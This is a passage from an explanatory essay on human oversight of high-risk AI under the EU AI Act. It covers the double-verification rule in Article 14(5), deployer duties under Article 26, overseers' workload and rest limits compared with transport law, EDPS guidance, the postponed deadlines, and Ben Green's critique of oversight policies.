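The second person has a different effect here from a second lookout on a ship. Either lookout can raise the alarm, so adding one reduces missed dangers. Under Article 14(5) both people must agree, so adding one reduces false alarms and increases misses. Suppose a system produces 100 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent:

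| | Correct matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 10 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 |

This is a sensible trade if the main danger is stopping or arresting the wrong person. But the reviewers probably see the same blurred image and the same system score, so their errors will overlap and more than one wrong match will get through. The EDPS paper describes two ways to organise a double check. One person can review the other's decision, which suits cases with time to deliberate. Or both can judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer, which reduces their influence on each other. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests independent judgements, but the text doesn't expressly require hiding the first reviewer's answer.

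The rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can do the most harm. The exception isn't automatic, so a person's protection could depend on the country.

### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

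Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority addresses some of the Polish advisers' problems, since an adviser whose manager prohibits overrides has no real authority. The "support" it requires could include breaks, a colleague to consult or a limit on cases, but the article does not define the term. The article's next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

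If an employer gives one recruiter 400 AI-ranked applications to check in an eight-hour shift, the recruiter has 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee the system effectively at that speed, but would have to prove it, because the employer has not exceeded any stated limit. The same is true if one person watches ten systems, works alone all night or goes four hours without a break.

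The provider's instructions could still limit an overseer's workload. If the provider set a maximum of 20 applications an hour for each reviewer, the deployer would probably have to comply, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. But providers have a commercial reason not to set such limits, since a system that needs more staff is harder to sell.

### What a limit looks like in transport law

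Transport law has long set numerical limits on work and rest. For train drivers on cross-border services, EU Directive 2005/47/EC limits driving to nine hours in a day shift and eight in a night shift. Ship crews must have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24, a requirement that the Commodore Goodwill's rota broke. An inspector can check a rota against such limits before an accident, and the lower limit for night driving makes some allowance for the body clock.

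People who oversee AI in Europe already have some of this protection, because Article 26 leaves other legal duties in place. The EU's Working Time Directive generally gives workers 11 consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period and limits night workers to an average of eight hours. The employer could follow both rules and still assign the recruiter 400 applications a shift.

Even precise limits prohibit only the worst arrangements and don't guarantee that the remaining ones are safe. The Lexington controller's break met the American minimum, but he slept for only about two hours. A limit on hours would not have helped the lone controller in Zurich, who had been at work for less than four hours. He needed a rule on staffing or on how many positions one person could cover. LaGuardia's tower met its minimum of two controllers, but both were overloaded.

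### Guidance without figures

The European Data Protection Supervisor has said more than the Act about overseers' working conditions. Its 2025 paper, which does not interpret the law, recommends healthy working hours and enough time for each review. It also warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare, and suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated faults. Airport security uses a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them.

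The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns some of this into questions that EU institutions can ask about their own systems. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and rotation between tasks. It also recommends that overseers have no other tasks while overseeing a system, advice that the 1993 complacency experiment supports.

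The checklist gives no figures for the maximum workload or cool-down period, and the EDPS says it is not a tool for assessing legal compliance. An institution could set its quota at 400 cases and still satisfy the checklist. Even so, a written quota gives staff and auditors something more specific to challenge than the Act's phrase "necessary support".

### The postponement and the unfinished standard

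The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates for these duties.

| Systems | Date when the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Products covered by Annex I | August 2028 |
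| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to delays in writing technical standards. It also weakens the Act's general training duty. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but they must now take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still contains the stronger duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems.

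The standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications that providers can follow to show compliance. One deals with human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a draft that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not specific to any sector. It therefore seems unlikely to set detailed limits on a recruiter's caseload or a night shift.

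CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets Europe's standards bodies skip the final vote on an AI standard if the public consultation goes well. They then deal with any comments in the next version. If they do this for the oversight standard, a proposal to add workload limits would have to wait until then.

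Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These matter to overseers because Article 14 requires an overseer only for high-risk systems.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human present makes a system look safe. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error.

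Green wants institutions to take responsibility instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

There is good evidence for his first point. Some of it concerns workload. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green notes that overseers often have many cases and little time. But rest and a lighter caseload would not solve everything. The EDPS paper describes experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before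 fairness.

In the 1993 experiment, people did the same kind of monitoring poorly alongside competing tasks but almost perfectly without them. This suggests that human oversight can be useful, and that lawmakers should pay more attention to the overseer's working conditions.

Green's second point applies only partly to the AI Act. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. A provider cannot lawfully sell a badly flawed system because somebody is watching it. But for most Annex III uses, providers assess their own compliance, which is much weaker than the public approval Green wants. The safety driver in Tempe was convicted while Uber faced no charges, which shows that Green's concern about blame is realistic.

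The case for a flexible duty is that oversight jobs differ too much for a single caseload limit. A radiologist may need several minutes for a scan, while a robotaxi adviser can answer many questions in seconds. A safe caseload also changes when the software improves. The EDPS paper rejects a "one-size-fits-all" model, and Green accepts that context-dependent standards can be appropriate. But a flexible duty is hard to enforce, because an employer can call almost any caseload proportionate until something goes wrong.

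A law could keep the flexibility but require each deployer to set a limit and justify it with evidence. An employer could plant known errors, measure how many its overseers catch at 20, 40 and 60 cases an hour, and set the quota below the point where detection falls. The EDPS checklist already includes workload quotas and planted anomalies, but not the use of anomalies to set the quotas. This method would be easier to use for scans or identity checks, where someone knows the right answer, than for recruitment, where two careful people can disagree about whom to hire.
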